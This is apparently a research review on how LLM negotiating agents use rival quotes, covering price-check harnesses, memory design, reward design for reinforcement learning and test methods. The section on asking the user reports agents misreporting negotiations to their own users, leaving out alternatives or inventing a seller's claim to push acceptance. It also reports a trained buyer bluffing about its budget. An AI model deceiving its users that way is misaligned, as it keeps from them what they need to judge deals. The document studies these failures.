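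With B's quote of 100 in the table, the ceiling is 105. If the agent tries to accept a price of 118, the harness blocks it and returns a message that B's quote still stands. The agent can then counter with up to 105 or buy from B. If the seller drops the price to 104, the harness allows the purchase.

Once B's quote expires, its row no longer counts, so the ceiling goes back to 150 and the harness allows 118. But B may well still sell for about 100, so the harness should first suggest asking B for a new quote. The harness should also respond to past prices, such as the ¥103.11 that GPT-5.6 Sol had once paid Ridge Express, with a question instead of a block.

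The MERIT memory benchmark gives some support for overwriting old values, since lists that did so handled changed facts much better than similarity search did. The rest of the design doesn't rely on the agent to remember to look, do the arithmetic or obey the result, which is where the model is least reliable.

The agent still has to bargain, because the check allows a price of 104 even if a more persistent buyer could have got 95. Telling the agent that its ceiling is 105 could also backfire if it treats that figure as a target, as some agents in the consumer-market study seemed to do with their budgets.

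### Keeping the evidence behind a note

A row that gives B's price as 100 is misleading if B offered that price only for orders of at least 50 units and the model missed the condition. The agent can check the terms by following the link to the original message. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of link in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, but for lessons from past tasks rather than prices.

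WikiTrace links each lesson to a summary and the full record of the task it came from. The lessons are partly guesses, because the system receives a success or failure result for each task but no explanation of it. According to one lesson from an older memory system, a household task was finished once an object was next to a lit lamp. The original record contradicted this, and an agent that followed the lesson failed a task it could do without any memory.

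Across eight sets of simulated tasks, the agent scored 79.5 on average without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone, and 90.2 with the links and an instruction to check doubtful lessons. Of the tasks it usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. Bad lessons can't explain all of these failures, since the agent failed 9.7% of the same tasks when Lee and colleagues reran it without memory. The links raised the cost per task by 17% compared with the lessons alone.

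Checking the source helped most after something had gone wrong. In the text-based simulations, runs where the agent looked up a specific fact after a blocked action scored 17.3 points higher than runs of the same tasks with lessons alone. For routine checks, the advantage was only 3.4 points. The agent chose when to look, so these groups of runs may differ in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a buying agent should reopen B's message when the harness blocks a purchase, but perhaps not before every order.

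A harness also has to decide how much of each supplier message to leave in the context window. Zong, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *MemPrice*, treat this as a budgeting problem. The "price" in the name is a charge for context space and has nothing to do with the price of goods. The system can keep each item as full text, a summary, a shorter abstract or keywords, or delete it. A model estimates how useful each version would be, and code then picks the combination with the highest total of

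estimated usefulness − charge per token × length

that fits within a fixed limit. The charge rises when the memory has been fuller than its target.

Suppose B's message takes up 200 tokens and has an estimated usefulness of 10, while a ten-token version with just the price and expiry date has an estimated usefulness of 8. With a penalty of 0.005 per token, the full message scores higher, 9 to 7.95. With a penalty of 0.02, the short version scores higher, 7.8 to 6, so the agent keeps the price and expiry date but loses the other details of the offer.

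Zong and colleagues tested this in WebShop, a simulated store where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. Using this method with GLM-5.3-Flash, the agent succeeded in 53.1% of tasks, compared with 43.6% when the harness dropped the oldest text and 40.8% when it summarized the history. The best competing method reached 49.6%. When the system could only keep full text or delete it, success fell to 45.1%, so most of the gain came from the versions between full text and deletion. Gains were smaller in AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps.

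Neither test involves bargaining. The system also depends on the model's estimate of usefulness, which could be too low for a quote that won't matter for another 195 turns. A separate table avoids this problem because it keeps every live quote, even one that looks unimportant at the time.

### Letting code set the prices

A stricter approach is to have code choose every price and use the language model only to write the messages. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) proposes this for freight brokers, who hire trucking companies to carry loads. A broker's pricing software sets minimum, maximum and target rates, and may change the target during a negotiation, for instance when fuel prices jump. The proposed formula starts the broker's offer near the minimum and raises it toward the target over ten rounds. The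 larger increases come early if the minimum and target are close together, and late if they are far apart.

Even a formula can take back an offer when the target changes. Suppose that the minimum is $1,800, the target is $2,100 and the broker concedes in a straight line, so that it offers $1,950 in round five. If the target then falls to $2,000, the offer for round six is

1,800 + 0.6 × 200 = $1,920,

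which is $30 less than the broker has already offered. Nguyen and colleagues prevent this by finding the first point on the new line where the offer is at least $1,950. That is the eighth, at $1,960, and the broker continues from there. If the new target is below $1,950, the broker stays at $1,950.

They compared this rule with a broker in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose the prices itself. Both negotiated with five types of scripted trucking company.

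| Result | Model sets prices | Rule sets prices |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered offers per negotiation | 2.64 | 0 |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 69.6% | 64.4% |
| Deals with companies that hardly conceded | 32.9% | 4.4% |
| Deals with companies that opened very high | 60.9% | 24.4% |
| Savings in completed deals | 0.642 | 0.690 |

The savings figure is the distance between the agreed rate and the maximum, as a share of the whole range. The first row exaggerates the case for code, because the prompt didn't forbid the model from lowering its offers. Adding one sentence to forbid this might have removed much of the difference.

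Another reason the rule's savings are higher is that it rarely reached a deal with the toughest companies, and deals with them save the least. If a failed negotiation counts as zero savings, the two brokers are practically equal, at about 0.45 for the model and 0.44 for the rule. Whether the rule was right to lose those deals depends on the price of another truck, which the experiment doesn't specify.

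A rule against lowering offers can also conflict with an outside option that improves during the talks. Suppose the buyer has bid 110 when B's quote of 100 arrives. The buyer's ceiling is now 105, so it should withdraw the bid, even if the seller resents it. Holding the bid at 110 could cost the buyer 5.

The pricing code never reads the other side's messages, so a persuasive message can't change the price. But the tested rule used fixed message templates, so the experiment doesn't show how the full combination of code and language model would perform.

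*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026), a second freight study, at first seems to offer stronger evidence for code. It simulated a market where each agent negotiates with several counterparts at once. Nine language models chose their own prices within limits that code enforced. They did significantly worse than the two strongest pricing programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none.

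The models were open-weight ones with 1 to 72 billion parameters, all from older generations. The largest DeepSeek model hardly ever made a deal because it was too slow for the researchers' computer and kept timing out. The comparison was also uneven in a way that matters here. The programs could see how an agent's other negotiations were going, but each model's prompt covered only the current one. The models therefore lacked information about their outside options, and their losses don't show that they would have ignored it. (The researchers work for Freight Technologies, a company that develops negotiation software.)

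Moving the decision into code doesn't help if the code never receives the outside quote. One program in the tournament effectively ignored its outside options. When de Avila-Armenta and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, they fixed the input for its other negotiations at a neutral value, and they left it fixed in the tournament. As a buyer of freight in a balanced market, the program earned $788 on average, while the other eight earned between $1,039 and $1,125. In one round that the researchers traced, it opened at about 94% of the most it could pay, and its counterpart accepted immediately.

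### Adding a tracker and a planner

A less restrictive option lets the model set prices but gives it better notes. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues built a harness that makes two private model calls before each message. The first updates a summary of both sides' offers, the other side's best complete offer so far, and what that side seems to want. The second plans the next message, with an instruction to resist any offer worse than that best one.

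They tested the two parts on 12 models, each negotiating a job offer with a copy of itself. The summary alone significantly raised the two sides' combined surplus for three models, and the summary and plan together did so for six. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, gained nothing measurable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained from the summary alone but not from the summary and plan together. Combined surplus mostly reflects how well the two sides trade one term for another, so these results don't show whether the summary and plan make an agent respect its outside option.

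A more relevant measure is how often a deal was at least as good for the agent as its own alternative. Most models were at or near 100% with or without the harness. With it, GPT-4.1 fell from 97.8% to 93.0%, while ERNIE 4.5, a Baidu model, rose from 95.0% to 98.9%. These rates are high partly because Zhu and colleagues screened the models first. They tested 232 models in a scenario where no deal was acceptable and excluded the 83 that made a deal at least once in six attempts.

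The extra text also seems to have made arithmetic harder for some models. In negotiations over several terms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly calculated the value of its own deal 80.0% of the time without the harness and 56.8% with it. GPT-5.2 was always right either way. For weaker models, this favors having code calculate the ceiling and putting only the result in the prompt. An earlier remedy that required agents to write out a trade before every offer didn't improve their deals either.

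A strong model may not need much help in a short negotiation. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 buy a property from business school students who had just finished a negotiation course. GPT-5 captured 60.3% of the surplus on average over 68 sessions. It did significantly better than the students whether or not it had the harness, and the harness made no significant difference. In a job negotiation over several terms, GPT-5 with the harness got 46.2% and the students got 53.8%, but with only 40 sessions the gap could be due to chance. The students had just been coached for that kind of task.

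These negotiations lasted at most six rounds, so GPT-5's results show that it can bargain well with instructions it has just received, but not that it would use a quote from 200 turns earlier.

### Asking the user

The harness could also ask the user to approve a questionable price. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how a user's involvement changes a negotiation by running eight models through seven bargaining games. One agent in each game could consult a simulated user, who also had to consent to the final deal. Both sides earned nothing if they reached no deal.

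The agent with a user earned 13.7% more on average than an agent that had only written instructions. The gain was 7.0% when the user gave real answers only before the negotiation began, and it disappeared (−0.3%) when the user replied to everything with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you." The benefit therefore came from what the user told the agent. The gain also varied by task, from 35.8% in a simple sale of one item to no measurable gain in two games where the players divide several kinds of goods.

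Users can only judge a price well if they know the alternatives, but agents misreported the negotiation to their own user in about 13% of runs, according to a language model that reviewed the transcripts. Misreporting here means making a false statement or leaving out an important alternative. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In one run, an agent pressed its user to accept by claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, which the seller had never said.

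An agent that asks its user to approve an offer of 118 might likewise leave out B's quote of 100. The harness can prevent this by showing the user the offer alongside the live quotes, taken directly from the table.

Consulting a user also made the agents less accurate in what they told the other side. They presented a flexible preference as a firm limit in 17.35% of runs with a user and 2.92% without one. In one case, the user had called a figure a strong target but not a minimum, and the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. Pan and colleagues found that this tactic did little to improve the outcome. A buying agent that presents a price the user hopes for as a firm limit could lose a deal the user would have accepted.

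### When the check is wrong

A check based on a table of quotes is only as reliable as the table. The four situations below show how the simple rule treats the offer of 118. In the first three, the table contains B's quote of 100.

| Actual situation | Correct ceiling | Rule's response | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's quote stands for the same item | 105 | Blocks | None |
| B's item is worth only 130 to the buyer | 125 | Blocks | 7 |
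| B has sold out without telling the buyer | 150 | Blocks | 32 |
| B's quote never reached the table | 105 | Allows | 13 |

In the second row, the rule raises a false alarm because it compares prices instead of gains. The buyer gains 32 by buying at 118 and 25 by buying from B. A developer could add a column for how much each alternative is worth to the buyer, but someone has to estimate those values, and a seller has an incentive to exaggerate the value of its own offer.

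The third row is the most expensive because the buyer may end up with nothing. When refusing 118 would end the talks for good, the buyer should refuse only if the chance that B's quote still stands is above about 71%, as calculated earlier. A firm block therefore makes sense for a quote that B confirmed this morning. For an older quote, the harness should pause the purchase and have the agent ask B, which usually takes only a message and a short wait.

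Some alternatives never arrive as quotes, so they don't fit naturally in a table of prices. The buyer might repair its old machine, wait a month, or do without the item. It might also pay a regular supplier a little more because that supplier delivers on time during shortages. The user can enter an estimated value for some of these alternatives, but the agent or the user has to judge others case by case.

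The harness therefore needs a way to override a block. If the agent can do this by writing that the seller's product is better, a persuasive seller can supply that justification. Requiring the user's approval prevents this, but users who see frequent false alarms would learn to approve without looking. None of these studies measured how often such a check would stop a good purchase, so a developer would have to test it on past orders before letting it block new ones.

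## Training agents to use what they know

A developer who can retrain the model could, in principle, train the agent to act on B's quote without needing the surrounding software to remind or block it. But most published negotiation training uses reinforcement learning that gives zero reward for walking away, which can train an agent to accept 118 when it should go to B.

### How reinforcement learning works on a negotiation

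Each episode is one full negotiation between the agent and another model, which stays the same throughout training. When the negotiation ends, a program turns the outcome into a single number, the reward. Training then makes what the agent wrote more likely if the reward was high and less likely if it was low.

A reward is only high or low compared with what was possible. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), therefore runs the same scenario several times and compares the attempts with each other:

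advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

In the basic form of this training, every word the model wrote during an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Suppose the agent noted B's quote at turn 5, chatted with other suppliers, and refused an offer of 118 at turn 200. If the attempt earned a high reward, training makes the note, the chat and the refusal all more likely. Over many attempts, the effect on the chat should average out because bad attempts contain just as much of it, but it also takes many attempts to learn that the note mattered. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

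Early in training, the model may use the quote too rarely to learn from it. If it uses the quote in 2% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts has only a 15% chance of including at least one that does. In the other groups, no attempt shows the benefit of using the quote, so training on them can't reinforce it.

Rewards for intermediate steps would help with this. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) avoid them in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* because they require a judge or a rule about good concessions, which would build in the strategy that the model should discover. That objection is weaker when the rewarded step is recording a rival quote, since a program can easily check whether the agent wrote it down. But an agent rewarded for writing down quotes might record every price it sees and use none of them.

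### A reward that favors the wrong deal

A natural reward for a buyer is the item's value minus the price, or zero if there is no deal. In the running example, accepting 118 earns 150 − 118 = 32 and leaving earns 0. But leaving is worth 45, because the buyer can go to B. Suppose the agent accepts 118 in three of a group of four attempts and leaves in the other. The average reward is 24, so accepting is 8 above average and leaving is 24 below. Training then makes the agent less likely to leave, although leaving was the right decision.

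The following correction is an illustration, not a formula from a published experiment. Let v be the item's value, p the price paid, and w what the buyer gains by going elsewhere:

- reward for a deal = v − p
- reward for leaving = w = max(0, v′ − p′ − c)

As in the reservation price formula, v′ is the alternative's value, p′ is its price and c is the cost of switching. Accepting now earns 32 and leaving earns 45. The average in the same group of four is 35.25, so leaving is 9.75 above average and accepting is 3.25 below.

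Subtracting w from both rewards gives an equivalent version, in which leaving earns 0 and a deal earns

(v − w) − p = 105 − p.

Accepting 118 earns −13 and accepting 104 earns 1. GRPO produces the same advantages with either version of the reward, because subtracting the same number from every reward in a group doesn't change the differences between them.

A designer could also let the episode continue until the buyer has bought from B or given up. Value minus total cost would then be the right reward, without a special term. If B's quote is sometimes worthless in the simulation, the agent could also learn how far to trust an old quote.

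In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) used a reward that didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad deal. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, first to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1 and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Each attempt could earn up to 1.5 points for valid tool calls and consistent bargaining, plus up to 1 point for the model's share of the gain from the trade. The model got 0 for its share whether it walked away or accepted a loss.

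| Result | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B seller accepts a loss, against GPT-4.1 | 4.00% | 0.50% | 4.00% |
| 8B seller accepts a loss, against o3-mini | 4.00% | 0.25% | 6.50% |
| 8B buyer's share of the gain, against GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 14B seller's deal rate, against GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |

No deal could benefit both sides in the scenarios in the first two rows, but one could in the last two. Imitation made the models more selective, and reinforcement learning undid this. The 14B seller hardly ever accepted a loss at any stage, so the larger model was less vulnerable.

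Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward and propose an explicit penalty for deals made at a loss, but they haven't tested it. Their reward does contain one comparison with a known price, a 0.25-point penalty for accepting a worse offer than one the agent has already rejected. This comparison covers only offers from the same opponent, so it would miss a better offer from B.

Tabacof and Joglekar's reward discourages leaving even more. Their sellers earn between 0 and 1 for a deal, depending on how good the contract is, and −0.3 for no deal, so even the worst contract earns more than leaving. This fits their simulation, in which they state that the seller "has no outside option," but a company with a second customer waiting would need a seller that had learned when to leave.

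### A buyer trained with a budget

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a reward that does penalize some bad deals. They trained Qwen3-30B as a buyer against an untrained copy of itself, which their software prevented from selling below cost. The products came from Amazon price records, with 802 for training and 128 for testing, and each negotiation lasted at most six rounds. The reward for a deal was

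(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|,

limited to between −1 and 1. No deal earned 0, and any bid above the budget ended the episode with −1. When the seller's cost was above the budget, the best the buyer could do was walk away.

In one test, the buyer had $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered its full budget, which would earn a reward of 0. The trained model opened at $10 and bought the cologne for $30, earning a reward of 0.79. The table gives results for all the test products.

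| Buyer | Average reward | Deals | Share of the gain in deals | Bids over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 83.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 37.0% | 0.2% |

The drop in bids over budget suggests that Bergemann and colleagues' proposed penalty could work, at least for a limit stated in the prompt.

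The buyer first learned to open very low, which led to many failed negotiations. It then raised its opening bids somewhat, and later lowered them again while still closing about 90% of deals. Liu and colleagues credit this last stage to better persuasion, which fits their transcripts, but they didn't test persuasion separately from the timing of concessions. Some of the persuasion was bluffing. The trained buyer told the cologne seller that it could go no higher than $30, although it had another $26 in its budget.

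The training also helped against a seller the buyer had not trained against. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer's reported reward was 0.408, compared with 0.182 when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. These figures are uncertain because the paper gives 0.408 both as the average reward and as the share of the gain in completed deals, although only 75% of negotiations ended in a deal. If 0.408 is the share in completed deals, the average reward would be about 0.31. The same correction lowers GPT-5.4's figure to about 0.17, so the trained buyer still leads. The trained buyer also beat the other models against sellers told to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost everything.

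The buyer's outside option never varied in this training, since leaving always earned 0. The buyer saw a product description, the list price and its own budget, but no rival quote. It learned to bargain hard and stay below a stated number, but not to use another seller's price to work out the most it should pay.

Suppose the trained buyer has a budget of 150 and still wins 84% of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. If the seller's cost is 40, the buyer would pay about 58, well below the ceiling of 105 set by B's quote, even if it ignored that quote. If the seller's cost is 110, it would pay about 116, which is 11 more than the ceiling. Averaged over many sellers like the first, the agent would appear to use its outside option. Liu and colleagues' formula would also give 0.8 for paying the second seller 118. If the formula used the ceiling of 105 instead of the budget, it would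 give the maximum penalty of −1.

### A score based on human preferences

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, score buyers partly on something other than price. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, simulates nine kinds of market, including one with a monopoly and one where the buyer can pay in installments. (Their MERIT score has no connection to the MERIT memory benchmark.) The buyer's score is

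1.01 × share of the gain + 0.88 × reduction from the opening price + 1.10 × match with the wanted item.

Each part normally runs from 0 to 1. The reduction is a fraction of the gap between the seller's opening price and its cost, and the match measures how similar the item's description is to what the buyer wanted. The researchers chose the weights to fit the judgments of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations. The score predicted those judgments better than profit alone.

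The formula has no term for an outside option. Suppose the seller in the running example has a cost of 80 and opened at 160. Buying at 118 scores about 2.03, and even paying the full 150 scores 1.21, mostly for getting the right item. Failed negotiations appear to score zero, since buyers that rarely closed a deal had very low averages. Training an agent on this score would push it toward almost any deal for the item it wants, whatever B charges.

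Oh and colleagues instead explained the score to the buyer in its prompt, which led models to estimate the seller's cost and calculate what a deal would be worth. For six recent models, the average score rose from 1.58 to 1.75 in markets with one product and from 1.54 to 1.79 in markets with several. Some gain is unsurprising when a model knows how it will be graded, but the researchers report that prices and profits were consistent with the scores.

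Training gpt-oss-20b to imitate negotiations that people had preferred hardly changed its average score in markets with one product. In markets with several, its average score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 and its deal rate from 65.3% to 93.1%. If failed negotiations count as zero, its score per completed deal rose only from about 1.51 to 1.57. The model mainly learned to close more deals, which is useful only when those deals beat the alternatives.

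### Training a model to act on its own estimate

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained six small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, to make decisions that match the probabilities they state. In one of their cases, a model reads about a student and estimates the chance that the student will drop out. It then has to decide whether to offer support. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, it should offer support whenever the chance is at least

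100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%.

Reversing the costs raises the threshold to 90.9%. A model that puts the chance at 60% should therefore offer support in the first version but not in the second, even though the facts about the student are the same. The researchers used 200 such cases from 20 subject areas, each with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing the decision.

Before training, when the models were asked for a short answer, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Yamin and colleagues then trained them on examples that paired a model's own earlier estimate with the action that followed from it. Errors fell for every model. For five of the six, the error rate in new subject areas was within 3 percentage points of the rate in familiar ones.

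The models had more trouble with new kinds of payoff, and still contradicted themselves in 16–43% of decisions from classes that training had left out entirely, such as bets and trades. Training on written calculations brought errors below 2% for three of the larger models on familiar descriptions. But on unfamiliar classes of decisions, three models trained this way did worse than their untrained versions did when asked to reason.

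By analogy, a buyer trained on rival quotes for office chairs might use rival quotes for laptops well but fail to recognize that repairing the old laptop is also an outside option. The analogy is loose because the decisions studied were single choices, with all the figures in the prompt and nobody arguing for the wrong option.

The researchers also removed some of the costs and trained the models to say which were missing. When asked for a short answer, untrained models correctly identified which costs they had in 11–43% of cases, while trained models did so in 85–99.7%. A buyer that knows B's price but not the cost of switching needs this skill, because it should ask about that cost before deciding.

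### Separate credit for planning and acting

*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried to narrow the knowing-doing gap by training a model to write a plan before it acts. The agent answers questions about scientific papers. It learns first from examples and then through reinforcement learning, with separate advantages calculated for the plan and its execution instead of one for the whole attempt. A plan earns credit only if the final answer is correct, and the amount depends on how confidently the model wrote the plan.

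A three-button version of the button test measured the gap across 3,200 decisions. The table compares the trained 7B model with Qwen2.5-7B, the model it started from.

| Result | PaperGuide | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning, share of all decisions | 16.5% | 13.7% |
| Correct reasoning and correct button, share of all decisions | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Correct button after correct reasoning | 50.3% | 41.6% |

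This is some evidence of improvement, on a test unrelated to scientific papers. But a model that ignored its reasoning and pressed one of the three buttons at random would be right about 33% of the time, so 50.3% is still weak. The percentages in the last row come from about 530 and 440 decisions, and decisions within a run aren't independent, so the difference is uncertain. Both models reasoned wrongly in more than 80% of decisions, which is a bigger problem than the gap.

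Wang and colleagues changed the training examples, the plan and the credit method together. They don't report this test for a model trained with ordinary GRPO, so the result can't show that separate credit made the difference. The earlier training of Gemma models didn't establish that reinforcement learning narrows the gap either.

### Episodes that differ only in the alternative

Even with a correct reward, an agent may not learn to use the quote. If B is cheaper in every training episode, the agent can earn the full reward by always leaving. A remedy is to train on pairs of episodes that are identical except for B's price. Suppose the seller's final offer is 118 in both, but B quotes 100 in one and 130 in the other. Buying from B is worth 45 in the first episode and 15 in the second. An agent would earn the following rewards under each of three possible habits.

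| Habit | B quotes 100 | B quotes 130 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept 118 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Always go to B | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Choose according to the quote | 45 | 32 | 77 |

An agent that always accepts or always leaves can't earn the full 77. In GRPO, each version would form its own group of attempts. Training on one group would make leaving more likely and training on the other would make accepting more likely, so their effects on the agent's general tendency to accept or leave would partly cancel. The remaining change in behavior should depend mostly on the quote.

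Training would also need versions in which the quote has expired or is for a different item. Otherwise the agent could learn to walk away whenever it sees a lower number anywhere in its context, and lose good deals.

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to train a negotiating agent on such pairs. Yamin and colleagues' training is the closest in structure, since it keeps the evidence fixed and varies the payoffs, but it involves no bargaining. The training in *Used Car Salesbots?* measured an agent's gain from an open-market price, but gave the agent that price as a ready-made limit. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* uses reinforcement learning to train a seller that talks to several buyers at once, so the seller has real alternatives. However, the seller's main problem is finding out what those alternatives are worth in a limited number of turns, not acting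 on a firm offer it already has.

Some tools for paired training exist. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes how to replay an agent's episode with one change to the prompt and the same random draws, so chance in the model's word choices doesn't hide the effect of the change. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) goes back to a point where an agent could have acted differently, uses a written lesson to get a better action, and trains the model to take that action without the lesson. The original action and the better one follow the same history, so the training doesn't show the agent how a different fact should change its choice.

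### Whether the skill carries over

An agent can get good results against new opponents without having learned to use its outside option. Tabacof and Joglekar's largest seller named contract terms in its first message in 26.0% of negotiations before training and in 99.7% after the more aggressive version of the training. Asking for a lot at the start could help against almost any buyer, and it doesn't require knowing about an alternative. The same goes for the $10 opening bid on the cologne.

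Gains can also depend on the opponent. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their sellers against two GPT models and tested them against GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When they trained the smallest seller at ten times the usual learning rate, its average score rose, mostly because it did better against GPT-5.6 Terra. On used cars, which they had kept out of training, only two of their eight main comparisons showed a gain clearly above zero, though that test was small.

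The most useful test of paired training would measure how often the agent's decision changes when only B's quote changes, in settings left out of training. The easier settings would use new products and sellers from other model families. Yamin and colleagues' results suggest also leaving out a whole type of alternative, for instance by training on rival quotes and testing on the option of waiting a month. The agent should also keep accepting good offers when the quote is irrelevant, because an agent that had merely learned to refuse more often would reject those too.

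The long gap between the quote and the decision may be the hardest part to train for. The negotiations in these reinforcement learning experiments lasted at most 6 to 12 rounds. Bergemann and colleagues' episodes used about 1,100 tokens per round, so 200 rounds would take 220,000 tokens per attempt, far above their training limit of 16,000. Starting each training episode at turn 200, with B's quote already in the agent's notes, would use fewer tokens. That could train the agent to open the note, compare the prices and act on the result, but the agent would still need separate training to write the note at turn 5.

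## Testing whether a known fact governs the decision

A developer who has trained an agent, or added a price check to its software, needs to know whether a rival quote now changes what the agent accepts. The usual scores don't show this. Final profit combines hundreds of decisions, and B's quote of 100 changes the right answer only for offers between 105 and 150. An agent that ignores every quote but bargains hard can therefore earn more than one that takes every quote into account. AnchorRatio, from the year-long shop simulation, measures individual orders, but that experiment didn't test whether changing an old price would change the agent's next purchase.

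Deal rates are even less useful. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which 13 models haggled over a single price in the same 1,800 episodes. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the possible deals and captured 52% of the available surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 closed slightly fewer deals, 99.3%, but captured 69% of the surplus.

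Asking the agent what it knows doesn't show whether that knowledge governs its decision either. In another TERMS-Bench experiment, the prompt gave each model the other side's limit, and the model had to report its estimate of that limit every round. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both reported it almost perfectly, but GPT-5 captured 97% of the surplus and GPT-4o-mini captured 18%.

### Changing only the rival quote

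The following test combines methods from several published experiments. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have run it in full.

1. At turn 5, B quotes a price for an item that the buyer values at 150 and promises to hold it for 30 days. Switching to B would cost 5. Nothing suggests that the quote will matter later.
2. The agent works on other orders.
3. At turn 200, with the quote still valid, another seller offers the same item for 118 and refuses to bargain. The agent has to accept or refuse.
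4. The experimenter repeats the episode with a different quote from B and keeps everything else the same.
5. After each decision, the experimenter asks the agent what B quoted and what the most it should have paid was.

The agent should refuse 118 whenever B's quote is below 113 and accept it whenever the quote is higher. The experimenter should choose quotes that expose plausible shortcuts.

| B's quote | Ceiling | Correct reply to 118 | Reply if the agent ignores B | Reply if it forgets the switching cost |
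|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| 110 | 115 | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| 115 | 120 | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| 130 | 135 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

As with training, the test also needs episodes in which B's quote of 100 has expired or is for a different item. In those episodes, the agent should accept 118.

The experimenter can test the effect of delay by moving the offer of 118 to turn 6 or turn 50, and the effect of distraction by filling the turns in between with unrelated work in some episodes and quotes for similar items in others. An agent that decides correctly at turn 6 but wrongly at turn 200 has trouble keeping or finding the quote. If an agent already decides wrongly at turn 6, better memory is unlikely to help much.

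Keeping everything else the same is difficult over 200 turns, because an agent that sees a different quote may write different messages and get different replies. The experimenter can avoid this by inserting a prewritten history between the quote and the offer, but then the test no longer covers the agent's own note-taking. Running both versions would show how much the agent loses through its notes.

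The questions have to come after the decision, since asking about B beforehand would remind the agent of the quote. In a long simulation, the experimenter should ask them in a copy of the episode, so that they don't affect later purchases either.

### What three kinds of agent would score

The results below are invented. Each agent receives the offer of 118 at turn 200 in 100 episodes where B quoted 100 and in 100 where B quoted 130. The last column assumes that a buyer who refuses the offer goes to B. Going to B is worth 45 if B quoted 100 and 15 if B quoted 130, while accepting the offer is always worth 32.

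| Agent | Refuses when B quoted 100 | Refuses when B quoted 130 | Recalls the quote afterwards | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets the quote | 12% | 10% | 15% | 31.9 |
| Remembers but doesn't use it | 14% | 12% | 96% | 31.9 |
| Uses it correctly | 93% | 4% | 97% | 37.7 |
| Refuses nearly everything | 90% | 88% | 95% | 30.4 |

The difference between the two refusal rates matters most. It is 89 points for the agent that uses the quote and 2 points for each of the other three. An experimenter who tested only the quote of 100 would have praised the agent that refuses nearly everything. The three failing agents have similar average gains, although they need different remedies.

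Asking about the ceiling helps identify an agent that remembers a fact but doesn't use it. If the agent answers 150, it never made the comparison. If it answers 105, it may have made the comparison and accepted anyway, or it may have worked out the ceiling only when asked. Similarly, an agent that passes the recall question may have remembered only when prompted, because the question names B and the item.

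Averages can also hide whether an agent acts on a quote when it recalls it. Suppose an agent recalls B's quote of 100 in 60 of 100 episodes and refuses a price of 118 in 50. If all 50 refusals are among those 60 episodes, the agent ignored the quote despite being able to recall it in 10 of the 60, or 17%. If the refusals are unrelated to recall, it did so in about 30 of the 60, or 50%. The experimenter therefore has to match the recall answers to the decisions episode by episode.

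### A right to buy at a fixed price

The closest published experiment is *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, October 2026), in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play a short contracting game. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a unit to one buyer's site, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the unit, so once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

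In some games, the buyer had an option, a contractual right to buy at $15,000. When the option was the only way to make a sale, the seller adapted the unit and the buyer used the option in all 288 games. In another version, the buyer could let the option lapse and offer its own price, which the seller could only accept or reject. In that version, no seller adapted the unit and no buyer used the option.

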